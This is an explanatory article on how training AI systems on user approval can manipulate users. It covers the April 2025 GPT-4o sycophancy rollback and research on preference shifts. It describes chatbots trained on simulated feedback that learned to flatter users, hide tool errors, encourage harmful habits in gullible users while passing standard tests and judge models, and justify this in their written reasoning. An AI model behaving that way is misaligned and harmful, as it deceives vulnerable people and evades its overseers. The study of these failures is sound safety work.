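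In the simulated news service, three versions of the method slowed the change in users' interests but did not stop it. They did not noticeably reduce accuracy, and they added less than 15 percent to training time. Users in this simulation become more interested in whatever they see, so even a random recommender changed their interests. An accurate one changed them faster because it kept showing users the same topics.

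The method is therefore safe only if unintended influence does little harm, a condition Farquhar and colleagues call *stability*. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically and hear from several sides. But in the seven-week experiment, X's feed changed which political issues people prioritised, which is some evidence against relying on that stability. Beyond a single step, designers cannot tell from experiments alone how much of the reward came from changing the user, so they need a simulator or further assumptions about how people would have changed.

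### Which version of the user should count?

Each of these remedies involves choosing which version of the user to serve. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues examined that choice with a model in which each state of a person has its own reward function. The same person can then judge an item differently when calm and when agitated, and someone has to decide which judgement counts.

They compared eight rules. The table applies each one to the ten-step example. It also assumes that the agitated user gives only 0.1 for a neutral item, and that without the system the user would see a default feed of neutral items.

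| Rule | Whose judgement counts | Choice for a calm user | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The user at each step | Outrage | Rewards influence |
| Final | The user at the end | Outrage | Ignores earlier objections |
| Initial | The user at the start | Neutral | Can lock in early preferences |
| Natural shifts | The user as they would have become without the system | Neutral | Gives up on improving natural change |
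| Constrained real-time | The user at each step, with no influence allowed | Neutral | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic | The user now, for one step | Neutral | Allows clickbait |
| Privileged | A version that the designers choose | Depends on their choice | They must justify the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every version, none of which may be worse off than without the system | Neutral | Often allows only inaction |

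The rules that choose neutral items seem to solve the problem, but they can look wrong when the same numbers represent a different situation. Suppose the "outrage item" is a workout, which an unfit person dislikes at first and a fit person enjoys. Most people would want a fitness assistant to recommend it, yet six of the rules could now keep the user inactive. Carroll and colleagues use this kind of relabelling to argue that the mathematics alone may not show which influence is legitimate.

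A system that follows the user's initial judgement can still influence the user. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there. Using the user's final judgement has the opposite fault. Carroll and colleagues compare it to the usual training of chatbots on people's judgements of finished answers, where a chatbot can win approval by persuading the person who judges its answer.

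ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, is the most cautious. In the example, it rejects outrage because the calm user would value ten outrage items at 3.0 and the default feed at 5.0. But if "without the system" means an empty screen worth nothing, both versions of the user gain from outrage, and the rule allows it. They acknowledge that inaction is difficult to define in practice.

They conclude that designers must either accept systems that do very little or make difficult judgements about which influence is acceptable. Their argument uses eight rules and some small constructed examples, so it does not prove that no better rule exists. They are fairly optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it.

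They note that their own model cannot directly express a person's wishes about being changed, and filling this gap is one possible way forward. The man on the sofa may dislike exercise and still want to become someone who likes it. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) build on this kind of distinction by separating immediate wants, practical goals, identity and lasting values. They propose judging an AI system by how it affects the development of all four. Among other things, people should endorse the changes on reflection, and the system should not manipulate them into changing.

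These criteria can distinguish the workout case from the outrage case, which the eight rules could not do from the numbers alone. But someone still has to decide what counts as manipulation and find out what people endorse. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that asking people about their preferences helps create those preferences. For example, people are more favourable to a medical treatment when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate.

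*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tried to use this effect deliberately, rewording questions to make people's answers better fit a learning method's assumptions. One rewording made the learned reward more accurate, while another gave inconsistent results. A company that asked users whether they endorsed how its feed had changed them could therefore influence the answers through its wording, and those answers would come from people the feed had already changed.

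## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default language model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. The reactions in this case came from real users, whereas in the recommender simulations researchers wrote the rules for how users reacted. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which followed a shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

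The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. When one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". The example comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

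### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. Users complained right away. The company monitored their feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the *system prompt*, the written instructions the model receives before each conversation, because this was quicker than replacing the model. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

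Goldman (2025) reports in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompt before and after the rollback. He said the old prompt instructed the model to match the user's "vibe" and tone, while the new one instructed it to be direct and avoid "sycophantic flattery". If he was right, the instructions may have contributed to the sycophancy along with the training.

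### How reward signals combine

OpenAI first trains a model to imitate good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. OpenAI has not published its formula, but the simplest way to combine the signals is a weighted sum, like Facebook's ranking score, in which each rating is multiplied by a weight that the developers choose.

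The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that it can also favour agreeable answers. The company believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The primary signal can weaken in this way even if nobody lowers its weight.

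Suppose the primary signal gives a candid answer 0.70 and a flattering one 0.60, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.50 and 0.80. If the primary signal has a weight of 1 and the thumbs signal a weight of 0.2, the totals are:

Candid: 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.80

Flattering: 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.76

The candid answer still scores higher, but its lead has shrunk from 0.10 to 0.04. Suppose two other changes each reduce the lead by 0.03. The candid answer stays ahead with any one or two of the three changes, but all three together bring its lead to −0.02, and training then favours flattery. Engineers who tested each change separately would have seen its benefits and only a small loss of candour.

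OpenAI thinks something like this may have happened. It had separately tested improvements in how it used feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own before OpenAI combined them. Memory lets ChatGPT use information from a person's earlier conversations.

### What each review found

OpenAI's *offline evaluations* run a new model on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. The April update's results generally looked good, including on behaviour, but no deployment test measured sycophancy.

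The OpenAI safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. The company also tested answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. Someone who asks for an opinion on a bad business plan is not malicious, and a filter for dangerous content would not catch an encouraging reply. OpenAI measured some other misbehaviour, such as deception, but used the results mainly to track progress.

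It then ran an *A/B test*, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with those of people using the old one. The measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers of the new version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

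The A/B test was a weak check on the thumbs signal because thumbs were also one of its measures of success. If flattery earns approval during training, it will probably earn approval in the test too, so the test could show that people liked the new model more, but not whether it was more helpful or more flattering. The test may also have missed slower effects, since praise that pleases someone once can become irritating after a week. OpenAI acknowledged in its first post that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

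By OpenAI's account, only the expert testers noticed a problem. They talk to each new model at length in what the company calls "vibe checks", and some said this one felt slightly off. OpenAI says they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. But a member of the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had found HH too eager to prolong conversations and validate users. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if that discussion took place outside the formal review, but they give different impressions of how much the company knew.

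### Why OpenAI launched it anyway

OpenAI had to choose between good test results and a few people's subjective impressions, or "vibe checks". It launched the update because users had reacted well, and later said this was "the wrong call". Willison (2025), in a commentary also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks.

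The good results did not contradict the testers, because none of the tests had measured what they were worried about. A company can't stop a launch every time a tester feels uneasy, but a sycophancy test could have provided evidence on whether the concern was justified. In a simple version, the company would ask the model for opinions on good and bad plans, vary how proud the user sounds, and count how often the verdict changes.

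OpenAI already had reasons to test for sycophancy. Its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy, and its competitor Anthropic had developed an evaluation for it in 2022. OpenAI's own researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. The company also says that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus.

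### Known facts and likely causes

OpenAI could establish from its own records what it had changed, which tests it had run, the results, and why it launched the update. It was less certain about why the model became more sycophantic. Its "early assessment" was that the changes had combined to cause the shift, and it said user feedback had "likely" amplified it. It found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

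Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a firmer explanation, reporting that teams examined what went into HH and found that training had given too much weight to conversations users liked. This supports the suspicion about thumbs ratings, but neither they nor OpenAI describe an experiment that separates the effect of those ratings from that of the other changes.

It is also unclear how new the signal was. Willison took the second post to mean that OpenAI had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in this way for the first time. But in the first post, OpenAI said that it generally trains its models with signals such as these ratings. The April update may have introduced a new use of data that already played some part in training.

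The late-March version that OpenAI restored, known as GG, was also sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. The April changes cannot explain the sycophancy already present in March, and the rollback removed only the increase since then.

### The experiment that would identify the cause

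OpenAI could find out more by retraining the model with different combinations of the changes and giving every version the same sycophancy test. With three changes there are eight combinations, including all three and none. Removing one component to see what difference it makes is called *ablation*.

If removing the thumbs signal made the model candid again, while removing either of the other changes had no effect, the thumbs signal would be the most likely cause. In the numerical example, removing any one of the three changes restores the candid answer's lead, so a researcher who removed only the thumbs signal would wrongly conclude that it alone was responsible. Adding each change by itself would reveal the mistake, because none of them produces flattery alone. If the model stayed sycophantic whichever change the researchers removed, then either more than one change was enough to cause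 the sycophancy or the cause lay elsewhere, perhaps in the system prompt. Researchers would need to repeat the training runs, since the same recipe can produce somewhat different models.

Researchers at Meta have published a smaller experiment of this kind. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's answers would receive a heart emoji, and used its predictions as a reward. They trained three versions of the chatbot with the same weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3), and changed only the weight of the heart signal. They then compared the versions in an A/B test with at least a million prompts each:

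| Weight of heart signal | Change in rate of hearts | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

Users gave hearts to only about 0.1 percent of messages, often at the end of a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The version with the higher weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who had not finished talking. Scores from the separate helpfulness model fell by 4 percent at the lower weight and 16 percent at the higher one. Because the researchers had changed only one weight, they could attribute these differences to the heart signal with some confidence.

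The smaller rise in hearts is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1 to 19 percent. The calculation also treats all prompts as independent, although one person may have sent many of them. The experiment did not measure sycophancy, so it does not confirm OpenAI's explanation, though it shows how to investigate it. Experiments with simulated users have tested more directly what training on approval can teach a chatbot.

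Han and colleagues also struggled to find out what else had changed. A sentiment classifier showed that the answers had become more positive, and reading samples confirmed it. But they write that this approach does not scale and can miss subtler changes. They found interpretation "doubly difficult" because users, not researchers, define what the signal rewards.

### Tests in later system cards

After the incident, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before deployment, give more weight to hands-on testing, and explain its updates better. Some of these changes appear in its *system cards*, the documents it publishes with new models.

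OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August, includes a sycophancy test on conversations that resemble real use. GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main model scored 0.052, where lower is better. OpenAI's A/B tests now measured sycophancy as well as users' approval. In early tests, sycophancy was 69 percent less common with GPT-5 among free users and 75 percent less common among paying users.

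OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the same grader produced the training score and the test results, the model may have learned to avoid what the grader detects while remaining sycophantic in other ways. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, raises the concern that such training will make sycophancy harder to notice. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had told Goldman much the same in the spring. An independent test that OpenAI had not used in training would help show whether this happened. The cards for two later models, GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.3 Instant, report no sycophancy score, although OpenAI may have kept testing without publishing the results.

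Tests for *emotional reliance*, or unhealthy dependence on the chatbot, came later. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced them in October and applied them retrospectively to the August model, which had launched without them. The scores below are the share of replies that complied with OpenAI's rules. Because the test changed over time, they are comparable only within a row:

| System card | Earlier model | Newer model |
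|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | GPT-5, August version: 0.507 | GPT-5, October version: 0.976 |
| November 2025 | GPT-5, October version: 0.986 | GPT-5.1 Instant: 0.945 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant: 0.952 | GPT-5.3 Instant: 0.992 |

The first improvement was probably smaller in ordinary use than on the test, because OpenAI built the test from cases its existing models handled badly.

By November, the test was part of OpenAI's standard pre-launch review. The *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) calls the drop in score from 0.986 to 0.945 a "slight regression", but the failure rate on these hard cases nearly quadrupled, from 1.4 to 5.5 percent. A/B tests also suggested a decline, though with low statistical confidence. This time OpenAI found the problem before launch, but it still released the model and said it was investigating.

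The tests then became more realistic. For the *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), OpenAI used simulated users who respond to what the model says, and scored every reply instead of only the last. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a trial in which the new model rewrote the final answer in recent, anonymised conversations, so that staff could look for deception and forbidden content in ordinary use. A similar check for sycophancy would have suited the April update well, because it would not have depended on whether users liked the answers.

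Both kinds of monitoring continued in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports no significant decline in performance on emotional reliance, and no increase in undesirable responses of this kind during online experiments. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports better results than the previous model on a version of the test for users under 18.

### Removing GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed all the older models, including GPT-4o, from ChatGPT's menu. Surge AI, a company that evaluates language models, describes a swift backlash from people who found GPT-4o more personable and GPT-5 stiff. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some users found GPT-5 colder and felt as if they had lost a friend. Such an attachment would probably have raised GPT-4o's scores in A/B tests of satisfaction.

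By mid-October, Altman had said that ChatGPT could be friendlier again, and users could later choose among personalities such as "candid" and "friendly". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users 5 percent by the end of the year. Users' daily return was also one of the measures on which HH had done best.

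## Chatbots trained on simulated users' approval

OpenAI changed several things at once in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, so it could not say how much of the model's flattery came from users' thumbs-up ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots almost entirely on users' approval. Language models played the users, so the researchers could decide what each user would approve of and see what the chatbots did to earn that approval. Carroll explained in a talk, *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, that if tricking users makes them give positive feedback, training on that feedback rewards chatbots for tricking them.

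### The training loop

The main experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training. Each round of training had four steps:

1. The chatbot held short conversations with simulated users, replying once or twice in each.
2. A user simulator, usually the original Llama model, rated each reply from 1 to 10 as the user would.
3. The researchers labelled the top sixteenth of the conversations "thumbs up" and the bottom sixteenth "thumbs down", and discarded the rest.
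4. A learning method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) updated the chatbot, and the next round began with new conversations.

Each reply's rating was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the simulator gave each one. If it gave 7 and 8 a 50% chance each, the reply scored 7.5. Slight differences between replies could therefore determine which conversations got a thumbs up.

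Many methods for training on preferences need two answers to the same question and a judgement about which is better. Users rarely provide that, but they do press a thumb under a single answer, and KTO can learn from such single labels. It compares the chatbot with a reference copy of itself. Let r be the logarithm of how much more likely the chatbot is than the copy to give a certain reply. Training tries to increase these values:

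Thumbs up: σ(β·(r − z))

Thumbs down: σ(β·(z − r))

Here σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, z measures how far the chatbot has drifted from the copy overall, and β controls how quickly the gains level off. Williams and colleagues set β to 0.1. An approved reply is worth 0.73 when r − z is 10, 0.88 when it is 20, and 0.98 when it is 40, so making the same reply more likely adds less and less value. Neither expression contains anything about the reply except its label, so a thumbs up makes a reply more likely whether it is the truth or a lie.

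The researchers expect other learning methods to produce the same behaviour, because they think the feedback causes it. In early trials, a method that only imitated the best-rated conversations gave similar results, though more slowly and less reliably.

### Four settings

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, wrote about 128,000 opening prompts for 28 sub-environments, which the researchers grouped into four settings:

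| Setting | Sub-environments | Opening prompts | What earned approval | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 12 | 76,800 | Support for a harmful wish | To encourage it |
| Booking | 4 | 12,800 | Not mentioning an error | To hide the error or discourage the booking |
| Advice on actions | 8 | 25,600 | Replies that led to a harmful but enjoyable choice | To make that choice more likely |
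| Political questions | 4 | 12,800 | Agreement with the user's ideology | To agree, however extreme the view |

In the therapy conversations, simulated users described a habit such as gambling, drinking or theft. One, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards, was thinking of selling medicine from work to pay for more. The trained chatbot called her plan clever and assured her that it wasn't stealing.

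In the booking setting, the chatbot's tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users gave low ratings to replies that mentioned the error. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to question whether the user should go at all, or to keep asking for details as if nothing had gone wrong.

The simulated users who asked for advice on actions were undecided. One transplant patient wondered about skipping a dose of the drug that prevents organ rejection, and the chatbot replied that missing one dose would hardly matter. Another model then estimated the probability that the user would go ahead, and the simulation drew the outcome at random using that probability. Users who went ahead enjoyed the experience and tended to rate the chatbot's next reply more highly. The chatbot therefore had an influence incentive even in a two-turn conversation, because it could gain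 reward by changing what users did.

On political questions, the original model already often agreed with users, and training made it agree more. When one user suggested that violence is sometimes necessary, the trained chatbot agreed and praised Stalin.

Before training, the model behaved well except in some of its advice on actions. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. This surprised the researchers, because their method explores only by random sampling, and the original model rarely produced anything harmful for it to reinforce. They suspect that the method was sensitive to subtle differences between harmless replies, such as a slightly softer warning that earned a slightly higher rating.

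### When two users in a hundred are gameable

In those experiments, every simulated user was *gameable*, meaning that a chatbot could get positive feedback from them by harmful means. This is plausible for bookings, since no user can see the error. It is less plausible for therapy, because many people would rather hear a hard truth than be encouraged in a habit they want to quit. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy-talk experiment with a mixture of users, only some of whom were gameable.

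The chatbot received notes about each user, similar to the memory feature in commercial chatbots. The notes described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. The simulator had different instructions for the two groups. In conversations about overspending, for example, gameable users wanted the chatbot to support their decision to overspend, while the others wanted it to tell them not to.

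When only 2 percent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to give them harmful replies and everyone else ordinary ones. Williams and colleagues illustrate this with two versions of a cook who had shouted at his staff and his wife. The chatbot offered to help the independent version explore the causes of his anger. It told the gullible version that his staff and family were weak and that his wife should be more submissive.

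A calculation shows why training favours this. Suppose ordinary users give good advice 8 points and harmful encouragement 2, while gameable users give good advice 3 and harmful encouragement 9. With 2 percent gameable users, the average ratings are:

Good advice for everyone: 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 3 = 7.90

Harmful encouragement for everyone: 0.98 × 2 + 0.02 × 9 = 2.14

Harmful encouragement for gameable users only: 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 9 = 8.02

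The targeted policy scores highest, so a company that compared average ratings would see a small improvement. The average harm would look small too, because 98 percent of conversations would contain none. An employee who read 50 conversations chosen at random would have a 36 percent chance of seeing no gameable users.

Breaking results down by type of user would reveal the problem only if the company knew which types to compare. Williams and colleagues tried several other ways of distinguishing the two groups, this time with half of the users gameable. In one version the groups differed only in favourite colour, which few auditors would think to check. The gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target the red group faster than it had learned to target "gullible" users, perhaps because the word "gullible" made the model more careful at first.

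In another version, both groups began with identical messages and notes, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by how they responded. It gave harmful replies in 75 percent of conversations with gameable users and 20 percent of those with other users. The researchers expect these figures to depend on the mix of users. If gameable users were rare and hard to recognise, encouraging a user the chatbot was unsure about would usually lower its score.

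The 2024 preprint said that the chatbot "will learn" to target a 2 percent minority of users, and the conference version changed this to "can learn". The later wording is better because the result depends on whether the chatbot has enough information to recognise gameable users.

The share of gameable users may matter less than their number. The researchers found that changing gameable users' share of the population made almost no difference to how much they were harmed. In a post about the work, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs*, they argue that a model can talk about Paris even if less than 5 percent of its training data is about the city. If they are right, the same proportion of gameable users poses a greater risk on a larger service. On a service with 500 million weekly users, one in 10,000 would be 50,000 people.

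### What standard tests missed

The researchers ran three public tests on the trained chatbots. One asks quiz questions and checks how far the user's stated opinion changes the accuracy of the answers. Another asks for feedback on arguments, solutions to mathematics problems and poems, and checks whether the chatbot is more positive when the user claims to like or to have written them. The third gives the model the beginnings of sentences and measures how often at least one of 25 completions is toxic. Lower scores are better:

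| Training | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk with added safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Political questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Advice on actions | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

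The tests detected blatant behaviour. Two of the three scores rose by half for the chatbot trained on therapy conversations with only gameable users. But the chatbot that targeted 2 percent of users scored no worse than the original model, the one that hid booking errors scored the same, and the one that talked people into harmful choices scored slightly better.

Harmful behaviour carried over to new situations. The chatbot trained to give advice on actions, for example, also told users that failed bookings had succeeded. The tests missed this because their quiz questions included neither a hidden error nor a gullible user. In security research, a *backdoor* is behaviour that appears only in response to a particular cue. Normally an attacker plants it, but here it came from ordinary training on approval.

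A tester who knows the cue can easily expose the behaviour. When someone who had never tried methamphetamine asked whether to use it, a trained chatbot advised strongly against it. After the researchers added two lines describing the person as dependent and trusting, the chatbot recommended the drug. In the comments on their post, the researchers guessed that standard tests would also give much worse results if the prompts included such descriptions. They thought a company could afford to test regularly with every user's stored memory, and that this would catch some of the harmful behaviour but probably not all.

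### Safety data and a judge

The first of the researchers' two remedies was to mix examples from public safety datasets into every round of training. Even when these examples made up 75 percent of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but they did improve the test results. The chatbot trained on therapy talk with added safety data did better than the original model on all three tests, so a company that relied on those tests would have thought it safer.

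The other remedy was a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, which read the conversations and removed the harmful ones before training. This often helped, but no version was consistently the best. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead learned to talk people out of booking. When a user who wanted a film festival pass worried about reading subtitles, the chatbot agreed that they could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first. Users might never notice being steered in this way, whereas they would eventually discover that a booking was false.

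The judge did badly there even though the researchers had instructed it to count hiding errors from the user as deception. It missed many manipulative conversations about bookings and harmful choices because each reply looked reasonable.

In therapy talk and political questions, the judge removed most of the harmful conversations, yet the chatbot still learned to produce them. The researchers suggest that it extrapolated from the cases that remained. Suppose a gambler rates a firm warning 4, a gentle warning 5 and a sympathetic shrug 6. All three replies may pass the judge, but from the ratings the chatbot learns that less resistance earns more approval, and it could extrapolate to openly encouraging the gambling. If this explanation is right, a developer who removed every harmful example would still have to make sure that slightly worse replies do not consistently get higher ratings than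 slightly better ones, which is much harder to check.

### The reasons the model wrote down

Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text might explain why the chatbot treated gameable users differently. The researchers took a chatbot trained on therapy conversations in which 10 percent of the users were gameable, and asked it to reason in a private scratchpad before each reply. They had not used written reasoning during training.

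They compared its reasoning for two versions of a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days and was struggling to stay awake at work. For the version who was open to other ways of handling stress, the scratchpad contained a plan to discuss the dangers of relapse. For the dependent version, it contained an argument that he needed the drug to keep his job and that a therapist had a duty to help him feel worthy and hopeful.

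The chatbot's reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good. Occasionally it stated a worse motive, such as keeping power over the user. In an extreme case, the notes said that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die if he took the drug. The reasoning led the chatbot to advise against the drug in only one of 20 sampled responses. In others it concluded that the doctors were wrong, or misread the notes as saying that he would die without the drug. Williams and colleagues call this *RL-induced motivated reasoning*, where RL stands for reinforcement learning. The model's reasoning supports whatever training has rewarded, much as people look for arguments for what they already want to believe.

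The comparison shows that the notes about the user affect both the reasoning and the advice, but not that the reasoning produces the advice. The chatbot had learned to give the same kind of harmful advice without a scratchpad, so the written argument cannot be necessary for it. The examples also justify the advice by the user's job, confidence or happiness, whereas such advice became more common in training because the simulator rated it highly. When the researchers asked the same model whether it is ever excusable to recommend drug use, it said that it never is. But a designer who read only the scratchpad would see the reasoning of a misguided therapist and might try to correct the model's beliefs about drugs.

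The way the researchers asked for reasoning may also have shaped it. They told the chatbot that it was there to help its patient, which invites justifications based on the patient's good. They also told it to keep asking why it had each goal until it reached "the root of my motivation", because milder instructions had produced only vague answers. In the booking setting, adding a scratchpad changed the behaviour it was supposed to explain. The chatbot still concealed the error, but it no longer made up booking details. The researchers caution that a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produces its answer, and they draw no definite conclusion about that process. One way to investigate it would be to replace the scratchpad's argument with the opposite one and see whether the advice changes.

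Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, studied motivated reasoning in more detail. They trained the same small Llama model to write its reasoning before answering, and rewarded it for a particular tendency, such as choosing safe options over risky ones. They then gave it written principles that called for the opposite. As training progressed, the model followed the principles less often and increasingly twisted them to support what it had learned to do. This happened whether they rewarded caution and asked for risk or the reverse. The reversal is good evidence that the training determined the conclusion and the model fitted its arguments to it, since bad reasoning alone would be unlikely to produce errors that switched direction with the reward.

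Howe and Carroll distinguish motivated reasoning from *unfaithful* reasoning, which misreports how the model reached its answer. Motivated reasoning can be an accurate record of a biased process, so testing only for faithfulness would not detect it. They also found that motivated reasoning sometimes led a small monitoring model to accept answers it would otherwise have rejected.

Another language model rated how motivated the reasoning was on a scale from 1 to 5. One of the two researchers scored 50 examples by hand and agreed with it exactly on 27 and to within one point on 46. The main weakness is that the researchers used a single model with 8 billion parameters and ran each experiment once. They also rewarded fixed tendencies rather than users' approval, so their results support the account of motivated reasoning but don't show whether chatbots target gameable users.

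### Simulated people and real ones

The simulation made harmful behaviour easier to learn in several ways. The booking tool consistently failed, and the chatbot's instructions stated that users would not know about an error unless the chatbot mentioned it. In the simulation, harmful choices turned out well for the people who made them. The simulator's instructions described what gameable users wanted, and in most settings the simulator and the untrained chatbot were the same Llama model, so the chatbot may partly have learned to produce what Llama rates highly. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, and say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge in plausible settings, not to estimate how common it is.

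They also argue that the simulation does not have to represent most users. If a small minority gives this kind of feedback, a chatbot may learn in training to find and exploit them, which is why the 2 percent result matters so much to their case. People may approve of a harmful reply because it validates them, because the harm comes later, or because they cannot see what the chatbot did. The argument is a good answer to the objection that most people are sensible, but it leaves open how reliably a chatbot could recognise gameable people from real conversations. The experiments with subtler cues only partly address this, because half of the users in them were gameable.

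The size of the model seems to matter less. Harmful behaviour also increased in three of Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. That is small for a commercial chatbot, and larger models might be better at resisting the incentive or at exploiting it. Longer conversations could in principle let a chatbot gain more by influencing the user, but when the researchers tried conversations of up to ten turns, training became unstable and harm did not increase significantly.

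The researchers did not test real users, because repeatedly releasing a manipulative chatbot would be expensive and ethically doubtful. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about whether answers were correct. Paid evaluators are usually harder to target individually, because a model has no information about who will judge its answer, while a chatbot that remembers its users has the information it would need to target them.

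Later work suggests that a biased minority of users can also affect a model's behaviour more generally. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) trained models on conversations with different shares of biased users. One model's rate of deception rose from 26.9 to 30.5 percent when 10 percent of users were biased, and to 33.5 percent when half were. With only 5 percent biased users, a score for honesty under pressure fell from 47.8 to 44.9. These changes are modest, but they appeared in general tests, whereas the harm to 2 percent of users appeared in therapy conversations.

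Choosing a better signal may not solve the problem. Han and colleagues, who trained Meta's chatbot on heart emoji, recommend signals that are plentiful, clearly positive or negative, and correlated with long-term satisfaction, measured for example by whether users return. A gameable user's approval could meet all three criteria, because someone who depends on a chatbot's encouragement may like its replies and come back every day.

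*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) provides evidence from real users of a commercial chatbot. Its developers trained models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs up or continue the conversation. The predictions agreed well with the developers' main measure of quality but were unsuitable as a direct reward, and after a failed experiment the developers used them only to help rank candidate replies. Users tended to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and goodbyes are common, and tended not to give one to replies that asked a useful clarifying question. The share of positive ratings also varied between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a prediction model could score well by recognising the type of conversation rather than the quality of the reply. These findings show that real approval has flaws that training can exploit, although they do not amount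 to evidence of manipulating vulnerable people.

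## Language models rewarded for improving a simulated user's mood

In the manipulation experiments, simulated users scored each reply separately. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) instead gave the simulated user a mood that rises and falls during the conversation, and rewarded a small language model for the user's mood at the end. They work at Tencent, a Chinese technology company, and wanted to make the model better at comforting people.

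In an earlier paper, *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques and colleagues (2019) trained chatbots on recorded conversations with people and rewarded them partly for how positive the people's messages sounded. But recordings contain only people's reactions to replies that were actually given, whereas a simulator can react to anything the chatbot writes.

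### How the simulator keeps score

RLVER ("reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards") takes its simulator from *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), where the same Tencent group used it to test how well chatbots support people. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, plays the user. Each user has a persona (an age, a job and a way of speaking), a troubling event to talk about, a goal for the conversation, and a hidden intention that the user must not state outright.

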